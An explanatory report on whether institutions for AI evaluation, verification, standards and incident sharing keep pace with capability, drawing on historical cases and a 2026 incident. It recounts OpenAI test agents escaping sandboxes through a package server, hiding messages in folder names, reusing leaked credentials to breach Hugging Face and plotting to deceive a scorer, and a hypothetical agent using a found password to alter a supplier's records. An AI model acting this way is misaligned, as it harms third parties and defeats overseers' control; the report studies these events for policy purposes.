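# Whether institutions for AI evaluation and incident sharing develop alongside capability

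## The question and the institutions it concerns

AI evaluation is the testing of an AI system to find out what it can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, do much of this testing themselves. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Private third-party evaluators such as METR also do some of the testing, as do government bodies known as AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute. People have also begun to set up ways to check developers' promises, write shared requirements and share information about failures. Most of these arrangements are young, and many are voluntary.

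People disagree about whether institutions for AI evaluation and incident sharing will keep up with the technology. Some expect these institutions to develop on their own as AI systems become more capable, because customers, courts and governments will want them. Others think someone has to build them deliberately, before they are needed. The dispute intensified after July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. It also tends to make little progress, partly because participants mean different things by "institutions" and "develop".

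### Four functions and one imagined failure

The institutions do four jobs: evaluation, verification, standard-setting and incident sharing. Evaluation examines an AI system, while verification checks whether a developer or state has done what it claims or promised. Standards bodies write shared requirements or test methods, and may certify that companies meet them. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its limits, and incident sharing means passing on reports and lessons to others who could suffer the same failure.

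Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent to clear a backlog of supplier invoices. Some invoices don't match the orders in one supplier's system, which the agent has no permission to enter. The agent finds an old password in an email thread, logs in, and alters the orders until they match. This clears the backlog, and the supplier notices the changes six weeks later.

The developer had tested whether the agent stayed within its permissions, and the agent had passed because no test left a working password where it could find one. An outside evaluator with more time or a more adversarial approach might have included such a test.

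The developer had also promised to run a monitor, a second program that halts any agent using a password nobody gave it. The monitor cost too much on long jobs, so an engineering team switched it off. Testing the model would not reveal this, because the model is the same with or without the monitor, so someone has to read the logs.

An inspector would also need a standard to check the logs against. The promise was for "appropriate monitoring", and unless a standard specifies what a monitor must catch and how long it may be off, the inspector can confirm only that a monitor exists. The hospital had much the same problem as a buyer, because three vendors advertised high scores for "staying in scope" and each had calculated the score differently.

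The supplier complains, the hospital tells the developer, and the developer fixes its agent. If no one else hears about it, a rival's agent with the same tendency later does the same thing at a bank. If other developers and evaluators get the report, someone writes a test that includes a stray password, the standards body requires that test, and inspectors check that developers run it. If a clerk had blocked the login before any order changed, the event would have been a near miss, meaning one that could foreseeably have become an incident but did not. People can learn almost as much from a near miss, but the hospital has even less reason to report it.

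Each job does worse without the others. For example, incident reports are hard to pool when they use different private vocabularies. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's shared scale for classifying nuclear incidents, which lets countries read one another's reports without arguing about terms during a crisis. The jobs need not belong to separate bodies, though. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed "embedded evaluators" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. These outside staff would have employee-like access to a developer, verify that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models. One team would therefore do every job except setting standards.

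### What "develop alongside capability" can mean

The phrase covers at least three claims, and they need different evidence.

One view, which may be called the sufficiency claim, is that growth in capability is enough, because more capable systems will do the testing and monitoring or will make people so much better at cooperating that institutions follow. The more modest pressure claim is that capability leads to accidents, worried customers, lawsuits and alarmed officials, and that people respond by building institutions. The construction claim is that adequate institutions appear only if somebody builds them before the pressure comes.

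If capability alone were enough to produce these institutions, similar ones should appear at about the same level of capability everywhere, whatever the local laws, budgets and scandals. Two countries that use the same models but have very different testing bodies would be evidence against that, as would a period of years when capability rose while testing bodies lost staff or access.

The pressure claim predicts that an identifiable shock or demand comes first, that a body to deal with it follows, and that greater shocks bring quicker and stronger responses. Shocks that passed without leading to such a body would be evidence against the claim. Some recent evidence supports it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that cyber fears pushed US officials into improvised regulation twice in one summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

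A defender of the construction claim would point to the word "improvised". The claim is about quality, so testing it means comparing institutions improvised after a shock with those that could draw on drafts, trained staff and test methods from before it. If the improvised ones mostly work badly, that supports the claim. One institution that started from nothing after the first alarm and still caught the failures that mattered would weaken the claim, and several would refute it.

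Every institution has founders, so useful evidence has to show when they started, not just that they built it on purpose. Historians can also find both an earlier accident and an earlier campaigner behind almost any institution, so a single success fits equally well with the claim that institutions arise from pressure and the claim that they arise from deliberate construction. The informative cases are those where pressure came and nobody was prepared, or where people prepared and no shock followed. These cases are harder to collect because institutions that never formed leave few records.

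### Who holds what

Hardly anyone defends the sufficiency claim in print, but a commenter did so under an essay by the AI researcher Stephen Casper. *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* argues that safety is a permanent political job. It gives the example of nuclear technology, which reliably does what its users want, yet the danger of nuclear war persists for institutional reasons. The commenter answered that systems far more competent than humans would change the whole situation, "most coordination problems being things you can solve by being smarter". Casper replied that this way of thinking goes with the idea that ordinary institutions must lose control to some small regime, which Casper thinks is unlikely and a handy excuse for harmful acts. The commenter denied meaning that. Even if the commenter is right, the argument applies to a world that already has such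 systems. It gives no reason to expect good testing bodies in the years before, when people would need them to get there safely.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, makes the pressure claim most clearly. In a September 2026 post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*, he argued that customers will turn away from agents that ignore their instructions, which gives developers "a strong natural incentive" to align their models with what users want. He added legal liability as a second incentive, and cited Meta's delay of its Muse model by several months as an example of a company slowing down without any agreement among rivals. His earlier essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, states the general theory: "People and institutions with competing interests naturally check and balance each other".

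Zuckerberg supports institutions for evaluating AI. Mathur (2026), in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, quotes him calling for a "larger and more diverse ecosystem of evaluators", and Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports his promise that Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for model releases and check whether releases meet them. In the August essay, he also proposed that developers give the government partly trained models to review. He thinks firms already have enough reason to do most of this.

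The incentive he describes is real, but it protects the customer. In the invoice case the customer was happy for six weeks, while the corrupted records belonged to a supplier who had never chosen the agent. Liability might protect the supplier too, if the supplier can find out what happened. The report of the Muse delay is also one company's account of its own good conduct. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the critic Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all. He argues that regulation shapes what markets reward, and that the present race for market share and investment, among a handful of companies with few constraints, is likely to produce the worst outcomes.

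People who make a calmer version of the pressure claim, that society will have time to adapt, often cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose essay "AI as Normal Technology" appeared in 2025. In his slides for a talk of the same name, Narayanan divides the path of a technology into invention, innovation, diffusion and adaptation, and stresses the big gap between a model and a useful product. Firms have to build products, change how people work and deal with regulation, all of which is slow.

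But the two authors have since said that this argument is about jobs and the economy, and they argue differently about misuse. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that policymakers can "invest heavily in improving resilience", meaning defences spread across society, or else be forced into harsher measures that work less well. This is close to the construction claim. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their original essay, objects that a technology's impacts can arrive gradually at first even if it is not continuous with earlier technologies. Another difficulty is that some failures don't depend on diffusion. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test, so no customer had to adopt anything first.

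Mengesha, of the University of Amsterdam, gives a reason to expect even well-meaning companies to prepare too little for failures. The benefits of preparing are spread widely, while the costs fall on whoever slows down or pays for standby capacity. Suppose, with invented figures, that writing up a failure properly costs a developer $5 million in staff time and bad press and saves each of ten developers, including itself, $2 million. The industry gains $15 million overall, but a developer that writes the report loses $3 million, so each one keeps quiet. Mengesha adds that companies like to stay vague because publishing a trigger for action limits their options in bargaining with regulators and rivals. Uncertainty makes the problem worse. In experiments on climate cooperation, joint investment collapsed when players did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay, even among players who wanted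 to cooperate.

This matters more for some of the four jobs than for others. Mengesha says that current effort goes heavily into prevention, including testing, and that coordination after a failure gets the least attention. A company can sell a better-tested model, but it can't charge for the help its incident report gives a competitor. So Zuckerberg may be right about much of evaluation, and Mengesha about incident sharing.

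An essay from Chatham House, the British foreign-affairs institute, is more pessimistic about foresight. It discusses binding rules between states and argues that rapid progress may become feasible only when the consequences of inaction grow too serious to ignore, as they did after Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis. It adds that crises often produce "governance of some kind", but that the quality of that governance depends heavily on earlier preparation. The essay thus combines the pressure claim, about when governance arrives, with the construction claim, about how good it is.

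The leaders of two frontier developers want these institutions to be built deliberately. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that "advances on the frontier are outpacing our understanding of the technology", and his *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposed a purpose-built US standards body. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, asked for prompt reporting of safety incidents and mandatory third-party testing modeled on aviation. Amodei also thinks market forces can help. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes how he tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice won them over, after which those companies "become much more interested" in it. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, but still wants legislation. Both men run companies that such rules would bind and might also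 protect from competitors. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. These interests are a reason to examine the design of the proposals closely, but they don't show that the institutions are unnecessary.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem for anyone who wants to build institutions early. While a technology is new, its course is easy to change, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, firms and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive.

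In the invoice case, a lawmaker in 2023 could hardly have written a sensible rule about agents and stray passwords, since agents that could do the job barely existed. Once thousands of hospitals pay their suppliers through such agents, switching the agents off would leave suppliers unpaid. Amodei uses this dilemma to explain his own record, writing that laws written ahead of time in 2023 and 2024 risked creating pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers, so Anthropic backed transparency rules instead. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding rules, and worries that even the early official steps are at least a year behind.

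The construction claim therefore faces the problem of missing knowledge, and the pressure claim faces the problem of lost control. But the dilemma affects some institutions less than others. A detailed safety rule needs to name the harm, while a reporting channel, a trained testing staff or a legal right of access to models doesn't, and these also produce the missing knowledge. Mengesha proposes an institution of this kind, a public registry in which developers, cloud providers and agencies file in advance what they would do in a given scenario. The speed at which control is lost also varies. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), as Meta does with some of its models, it can't recall the copies.

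### Existence and adequacy

In this report, an institution is adequate if it detects the failures that matter and gets them corrected in time. Its founding date is weak evidence of adequacy, because an institution can appear on time and still fail.

The UK AI Security Institute had staff, methods and two years of voluntary access from developers, but no legal power to require testing. In September 2026 Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to it for testing before release, which Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) calls a first for a major model. Mengesha notes that countries' capacity to carry out the International Health Regulations, which oblige them to report outbreaks, lags behind what they have formally agreed, and warns that companies might likewise file detailed emergency plans they could not or would not carry out. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing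 the Frontier Essay*, thinks the best practice on offer is "still woefully inadequate". If he is right, it would not be enough even if every company copied it.

Much of the disagreement comes from this. Someone who holds the pressure claim can point to a growing list of existing bodies, but someone who holds the construction claim can accept the whole list and still ask which of those bodies would have caught the agent with the password.

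## How accidents bring institutions about

Political scientists who have studied how accidents lead to institutions think an accident is rarely enough by itself. If pressure produces institutions, accidents should supply much of it, as when a boiler bursts, people die, and a legislature sets up an inspectorate. Two ideas from this research help explain what else is needed.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland described a "focusing event" as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the harm affects a particular place or community. The public and policymakers learn of it at the same time, so officials and industry can't play it down before the public hears about it.

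John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examines how health and transport issues gained and lost attention in Washington. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less separately: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists work on for years, and politics, meaning elections, public moods and changes of personnel. When the streams meet, a "policy window" opens for a while, and people try to push through the proposals they favour. On this account, the proposal adopted after an accident was usually developed before it, and one drafted afterwards may come too late.

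### From harm to institution

Together, these ideas suggest a sequence of six steps: a visible harm, an agreed cause, public attention, an existing plan, a powerful sponsor, and an institution. The sequence can break down at any step.

An accident can lead to a new institution only if people outside the organization responsible know about the harm. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's part only in 1992, so for years there was no agreed accident to respond to. Harm that comes a little at a time is also less likely to lead to a new institution. Cars killed Americans from 1899 onwards, mostly one or two at a time, and Congress created a federal agency for vehicle safety only in 1966.

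People who disagree about the cause of an accident will want different institutions. Steamboat engineers argued for years over whether boilers burst from too much pressure, too little water, weak iron or an explosive gas that formed inside. Agreeing on a culprit can also be a problem, because if everyone blames a drunken engineer, a court can punish him and nobody sees a need for inspectors.

How much attention an accident gets depends on what else is in the news. The steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi on 27 April 1865 and killed more than a thousand people, many of them Union soldiers on their way home from prison camps. The newspapers were full of Lincoln's murder and the end of the Civil War, and Congress didn't overhaul steamboat inspection until 1871.

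Legislators who have no plan ready after an accident pass whatever they can write quickly. Preparing a plan in advance is also risky, because its supporters will present it as the answer to almost any accident, including one it would not have prevented.

Whether a disaster leads to a new institution often depends on whether someone sponsors one. Birkland found that a standing community of scientists and engineers pressed for federal programmes after each large earthquake, while hurricanes, which did at least as much damage, had no comparable group. Expert advocates still need the support of someone with votes or a budget. Even with a sponsor, the resulting institution may not work, as happened with the first American law on steamboats.

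### Boilers, a poisonous medicine and a worm

In 1816 a boiler on the steamboat *Washington* exploded on the Ohio River and killed several people. More explosions followed, and an 1824 House bill to address them failed. In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, began experiments on why boilers burst, with money from the US Treasury. It rejected the theory that explosive gas was the cause, and in 1836 it sent Congress its findings and a draft bill. Congress therefore already had an explanation and a plan when the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati in April 1838, killing about 150 people. It passed a steamboat safety law that July.

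The 1838 Act took little from the draft. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, and shipowners paid them a fee for each certificate. The law did not tell inspectors how to test a boiler or define a competent engineer. By 1848 the Commissioner of Patents had counted more than 230 steamboat explosions since 1816, with over 2,500 deaths. After another run of disasters, including the *Saluda* in April 1852, Congress passed a second Act on 30 August 1852. It required pressure tests, licensed engineers and pilots, and set up a corps of federal inspectors under nine supervisors. In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), John Burke credits the 1852 Act with a marked fall in deaths.

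The case partly supports both sides of the argument about pressure and construction. The Franklin Institute had done the preparatory work, but it took fourteen more years of explosions for Congress to use it properly. When Congress acted, it had test methods to write into the law.

Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs that worked against bacterial infections. In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling it as a liquid, dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because Massengill had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not.

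A bill to replace the old drug law had been before Congress since June 1933. The Senate passed a version in March 1937, which then stalled in the House. President Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths from the elixir. The timing suggests a policy window, but the deaths also changed the bill, because earlier versions had not generally required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress had meanwhile removed another obstacle, unrelated to the elixir, by settling a long dispute over which agency should police drug advertising.

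In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin argue that the deaths had their effect because of how the FDA and its allies, including women's organisations, interpreted them for Congress and the public. The FDA presented the affair as what happens when anyone may sell an untested new drug, rather than as the crime of one careless firm, and this made the case for a gatekeeper. If they are right, someone has to carry out the "agreed cause" step, and it helps if an agency already exists to do it.

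The computer case went much faster. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the internet. Because of a design mistake, it kept reinfecting the same machines until they stalled. By a common but rough estimate, it reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then connected. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed it within days, but many sites had disconnected themselves in alarm and couldn't receive the fixes by email. Within about a month, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had paid for the network's development, responded by founding the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, in an institute that the Defense Department already funded.

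Conditions here favoured speed. Anyone who could read the code could check the cause, the victims could build the remedy themselves, and DARPA needed no vote in Congress. CERT also demanded little, since it could collect reports and send out warnings but could not make anybody repair a machine. It handled 132 incidents in 1989, its first full year. After another worm that October showed that the new response teams didn't coordinate well, they formed an international forum in 1990. Inspectors who can keep a boat in port, or officials who can keep a drug off the market, impose much more on the people they regulate, and in these cases it took much longer to establish them.

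### How long it has taken

The lag in the table is the time from a technology's first serious harm to a working institution that deals with it. The starting dates are judgement calls, and another historian could place several of them a decade earlier or later.

| Technology | First serious harm | Accident usually credited | Working institution | Lag | Time from the credited accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
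| Cars, US | First recorded death, 1899 | None | Federal vehicle safety agency, 1966 | 67 years | – |
| River steamboats, US | *Washington*, 1816 | *Saluda* and others, 1852 | Federal inspectors, August 1852 | 36 years | 5 months |
| Medicines, US | Deaths from headache powders, on record by 1909 | Elixir Sulfanilamide, October 1937 | Safety review of new drugs, June 1938 | At least 29 years | 8 months |
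| Nuclear reactors, international | Windscale fire, 1957 | Chernobyl, April 1986 | Treaty on early notification, October 1986 | 29 years | 6 months |
| Aircraft, US | First passenger killed, 1908 | None | Federal aeronautics branch, 1926 | 18 years | – |
| Oil tankers, US | *Argo Merchant* wreck, 1976 | *Exxon Valdez*, March 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, August 1990 | 14 years | 17 months |
| Railways, Britain | Death of William Huskisson, 1830 | None | Railway Inspectorate, 1840 | 10 years | – |
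| Networked computers, US | "Christmas Tree" program, 1987 | Morris worm, November 1988 | CERT Coordination Center, late 1988 | 1 year | 1 month |

The median lag is about 24 years, but no institution in the last column took more than a year and a half. The short times are partly an illusion, since people credit an accident with an institution because the institution came soon after it. If the 1838 Act had worked, the *Moselle* would be in the third column instead of the *Saluda*. The nuclear industry's own safety body, which American utilities founded within months of Three Mile Island in 1979, would add another short time.

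All eight rows also end in an institution, so we can't use the table to estimate how often accidents lead to one. That would require starting from a list of accidents and following each one forward. Some serious accidents don't lead to an institution. In 1930 a contaminated ginger extract, which people drank for its alcohol during Prohibition, paralysed tens of thousands of Americans. It harmed far more people than the elixir did, but Congress passed no drug law. The victims were mostly poor, the blame fell on bootleggers who had broken existing rules, and no reform bill was pending yet.

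Even when a bill is already pending, an accident may not lead to a law. In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators examined the cause, and the press covered the death heavily. Congress already had a bill on self-driving cars before it, but the bill died that December.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to use a given flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, the "flag". Most of the agents discussed here ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It kept the agents in sandboxes,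 closed environments without internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal server running Artifactory.

The first signs of trouble came two months earlier, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. On 8 May an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task whose files were on Google Drive, which it couldn't reach, so it tried to break through the Artifactory server to get them. On 12 May another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through the server, and an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden access.

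On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the server. Responders then discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it, blocked the routes they knew about and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. The incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

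By 8 July agents had found another way out. They built a new board by writing messages into folder names. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. On 11 July an agent ran its first command on Hugging Face's systems, and in under 13 hours agents went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the company's dataset-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

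OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the board, where they shared more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use didn't allow a break-in. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags without solving anything. But they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by the wrong route, so hundreds of agents spent days on ways to deceive it. As METR understands it, OpenAI had built no such check. The attack grew out of the agents' attempts to learn how the scoring worked.

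Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system and stated that the model behind it was not yet known. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. A new alarm on 19 July led OpenAI's responders to files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion. OpenAI announced its part in the incident on 21 July.

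### Attention without an agreed cause

The world learned of this break-in because the victim published it, without knowing who was responsible. Similar accidents had led to nothing because hardly anyone knew of them. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) lists a test in May during which Google's Gemini hacked three companies, and an incident on 18 June in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal. The public heard about both only in September, and Google confirmed its case after *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

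The cause has been harder to settle. OpenAI's first announcement (2026) described models "hyperfocused" on ExploitGym that broke in to steal test solutions, while METR found that the same agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer. There is also disagreement about who was at fault. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher quoted in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, objected to describing AI as "going rogue" because it shifts the blame from the company to the model. Industry critics likewise attribute many of the incidents to poor security at the companies.

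The two readings call for different institutions. If the problem is the models' dispositions, developers need outside evaluators who study how agents behave and why. If the problem is an insecure server and an ignored alarm, they need something closer to a security inspectorate. OpenAI's report gives evidence for both readings. It treats the agents' conduct as misaligned, but it also says that the system now monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The outside investigators could not determine which reading was right, because OpenAI's handling of the warnings was outside their remit. They spent six days on the premises, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

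Independent researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller later found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports his view that catching this in May could have prevented the July attack.

### What had followed by December 2026

These are the main reactions in order, including some that had other causes as well:

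- 23 July: two members of Congress introduced a bill to make developers of the most powerful systems keep the means to throttle, suspend or shut them down.
- Late July: METR asked companies to log such incidents systematically and open the worst to deep investigation, ideally by independent researchers, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported.
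- 30 July: Anthropic disclosed, after a review of more than 141,000 test runs, that its models had broken into three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August.
- 26 August: OpenAI and METR published their reports.
- Mid-September: Dario Amodei cited the attack when he called for a slower pace of development.
- 18 September: California's governor ordered an expert group to recommend stronger AI safety laws within two months.
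- 29 September: six companies signed a White House accord on controls and audits.
- October: the EU's AI Office, which OpenAI had notified of the attack, judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*.
- 16 October: three US agencies, including the standards agency NIST, published voluntary practices for handling incidents in AI training and testing.
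- 10 November: Australia announced plans for binding rules and a regulator.
- 18 November: California published its recommendations, which include safety standards and state emergency powers, as Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, reported.
- November: more than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to assess the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on its response.

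That is a lot of activity for four and a half months, but much of it consists of investigations, recommendations and promises. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta found no US federal law that clearly required a company to report an AI breakout. California already had a reporting law, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that state officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the law's threshold.

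### What the attack caused and what it sped up

Several of the plans predated the accident. Demis Hassabis had proposed his standards body on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face's disclosure and a week before anyone publicly connected the break-in with OpenAI. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026) reports that he was already talking to the White House and wanted the body at work "before year-end". It also reports that the administration had favoured a hands-off approach until the scare over Anthropic's Mythos model. By 16 July, Axios was reporting that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all wanted independent testing of frontier models before release. NIST had held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May. The bill of 23 July appeared two days after OpenAI's announcement, so somebody probably had a draft ready.

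So the attack can't have caused the idea of a testing body or of federal guidance on incidents, but it probably made both more urgent. The size of its effect is difficult to measure because support for Hassabis's proposal was growing anyway. Kahn (2026) wrote about this momentum in *A FINRA for AI?* on the day of OpenAI's announcement. FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers, was Hassabis's model.

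Other results probably would not have happened without the attack. METR would have had no incident of this kind to investigate, the AI Office would have had no such disclosure to judge, and OpenAI would have had less reason to cut off its research machines' internet access. OpenAI says that many of the training methods it now applies more widely were in development well before July, so the attack sped up some of its reforms rather than starting them.

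The Australian plan and the White House accord fall somewhere in between. Australia was reacting to a breach of its own portal. The accord came a day after OpenAI cancelled a model release over safety concerns, and a few days after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. These causes may not be fully separate. After July, companies searched their old test records and outside researchers searched the web for traces of agents, and some of the later cases might not have been found otherwise. If so, the attack's largest effect was to make other accidents visible. James Dempsey, a lecturer at Berkeley's law school, writes in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that the incidents generated a regulatory "whirlwind", but also notes that they followed earlier alarm over AI models' ability to find security flaws.

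In the United States, the weak step was finding a sponsor. President Trump presided over the accord, but Fladgate records that in the same month he dismissed safety warnings as a "hoax" at the United Nations. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted antitrust exemptions to coordinate on safety. Without a sponsor in the White House, plans that needed legislation had to wait for Congress.

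The politics then shifted, only partly because of AI. Democrats won both houses in November, and in an NBC exit poll more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting, and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. The new Congress meets in January 2027, about six months after the attack. Any bill it passes would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

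## What buyers, insurers and courts bring about

A testing body can form without an accident or an act of Congress if someone will pay for the tests. Buyers may pay when they can't judge a product themselves, insurers when they would have to cover its failures, and manufacturers when they fear lawsuits. Zuckerberg's argument that customers and liability keep AI developers careful depends on this kind of demand, which produced some of the oldest testing bodies still operating.

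### Buyers who can't tell good from bad

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains how buyers' ignorance can ruin a market. Suppose half the used cars in a town are worth $10,000 to a buyer and the other half, the "lemons", are worth $4,000. Sellers know which cars are which, but buyers don't, so a buyer will offer at most the average, $7,000. An owner who values a good car at $9,000 won't sell at that price. The good cars leave the market, buyers realise that only lemons remain, and the price drops to $4,000.

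Akerlof discussed institutions that counteract this, such as guarantees, brand names and professional licences. A tester's certificate can do the same. The owner of a good car would pay up to $1,000 for a certificate that buyers believed, because the car would then sell for $10,000. The owner of a lemon would pay up to $6,000 for a false certificate, so the tester is useful only if it refuses that offer.

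Buyers of AI agents have the same difficulty. When each vendor scores its agents in its own way, as in the invoice example, a careful vendor can't prove its care and charge for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 500 firms in the UK alone sell AI assurance, meaning checks on AI systems. Few if any are accredited by the national accreditation service. A hospital that can't judge an agent may not be able to judge its certifier either. In that case, good certifiers can't prove their quality to buyers, just as owners of good cars can't.

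### When it pays an insurer to inspect

An insurer has a stronger motive than a certifier to find faults, because it loses money when it misses one. Let Δp be the amount by which inspection cuts the yearly probability of an accident, L the loss, C the cover (the most the insurer will pay) and k the yearly cost of inspecting. Inspection is worth the insurer's money if

Δp × min(L, C) > k

where min(L, C) is the smaller of the loss and the cover.

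Suppose a boiler explosion at a factory would do $5 million of damage, all of it insured, and inspection cuts its yearly probability from 1% to 0.5%. The insurer's expected payout falls by 0.005 × $5 million, or $25,000 a year, so it can spend up to that much each year on inspection. Society's expected loss falls by the same amount, so the insurer's interest matches the public's.

Suppose an AI accident could do $100 billion of damage, the policy pays at most $100 million, and an inspection cuts the yearly probability of an accident by 0.01 percentage points. The inspection saves the insurer an expected 0.0001 × $100 million, or $10,000, and saves society an expected 0.0001 × $100 billion, or $10 million. If the inspection costs $1 million, it is worth ten times its price to society, but the insurer would lose $990,000 by paying for it.

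Insurers also inspect for reasons the formula leaves out. They want to turn away bad customers, and large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that, according to people in the industry, insurers give far more attention to policies above about $100 million than to smaller ones. But these motives would have to be very strong to close a gap of a thousand to one.

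### Factory boilers

Federal inspectors had examined steamboat boilers since 1852, but most American factory owners could run a boiler that nobody had checked. Steam users in Manchester, England, had set up an inspection association in 1855 after a disastrous explosion. The association did not pay for losses, and another company began selling boiler insurance in 1859.

The Polytechnic Club, a discussion group in Hartford, Connecticut, also took up the idea of combining boiler inspection with insurance. Its members thought insurance would both encourage inspection and guarantee that it was done well, according to Munich Re, the German reinsurer that now owns the resulting company. That company, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, opened in 1866. Boiler owners paid for the inspections through their premiums.

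Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed the company's report on one February's work. The company's inspectors made 180 visits and examined 332 boilers, but they looked inside only 84, about a quarter, although corrosion and cracks often start there. They also tested 18 by hydraulic pressure, filling the boiler with water and raising the pressure to see whether it held.

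HSB's *The Company* claims that its "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for designing, building and maintaining boilers. But by 1905, after forty years of voluntary inspection, the total number of boiler explosions in the United States had not fallen. Hartford's magazine, *The Locomotive*, counted about 170 in 1880 and about 450 in 1905. The rise doesn't mean that Hartford's inspections failed, because there were many more boilers by 1905 and Hartford inspected only its customers'.

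In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, and Ohio followed in 1911. Manufacturers then faced the prospect of different rules in every state. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee to write a common code and adopted the code in 1915. Most states later wrote it into law, and many accept inspection by a qualified insurance inspector instead of a public official.

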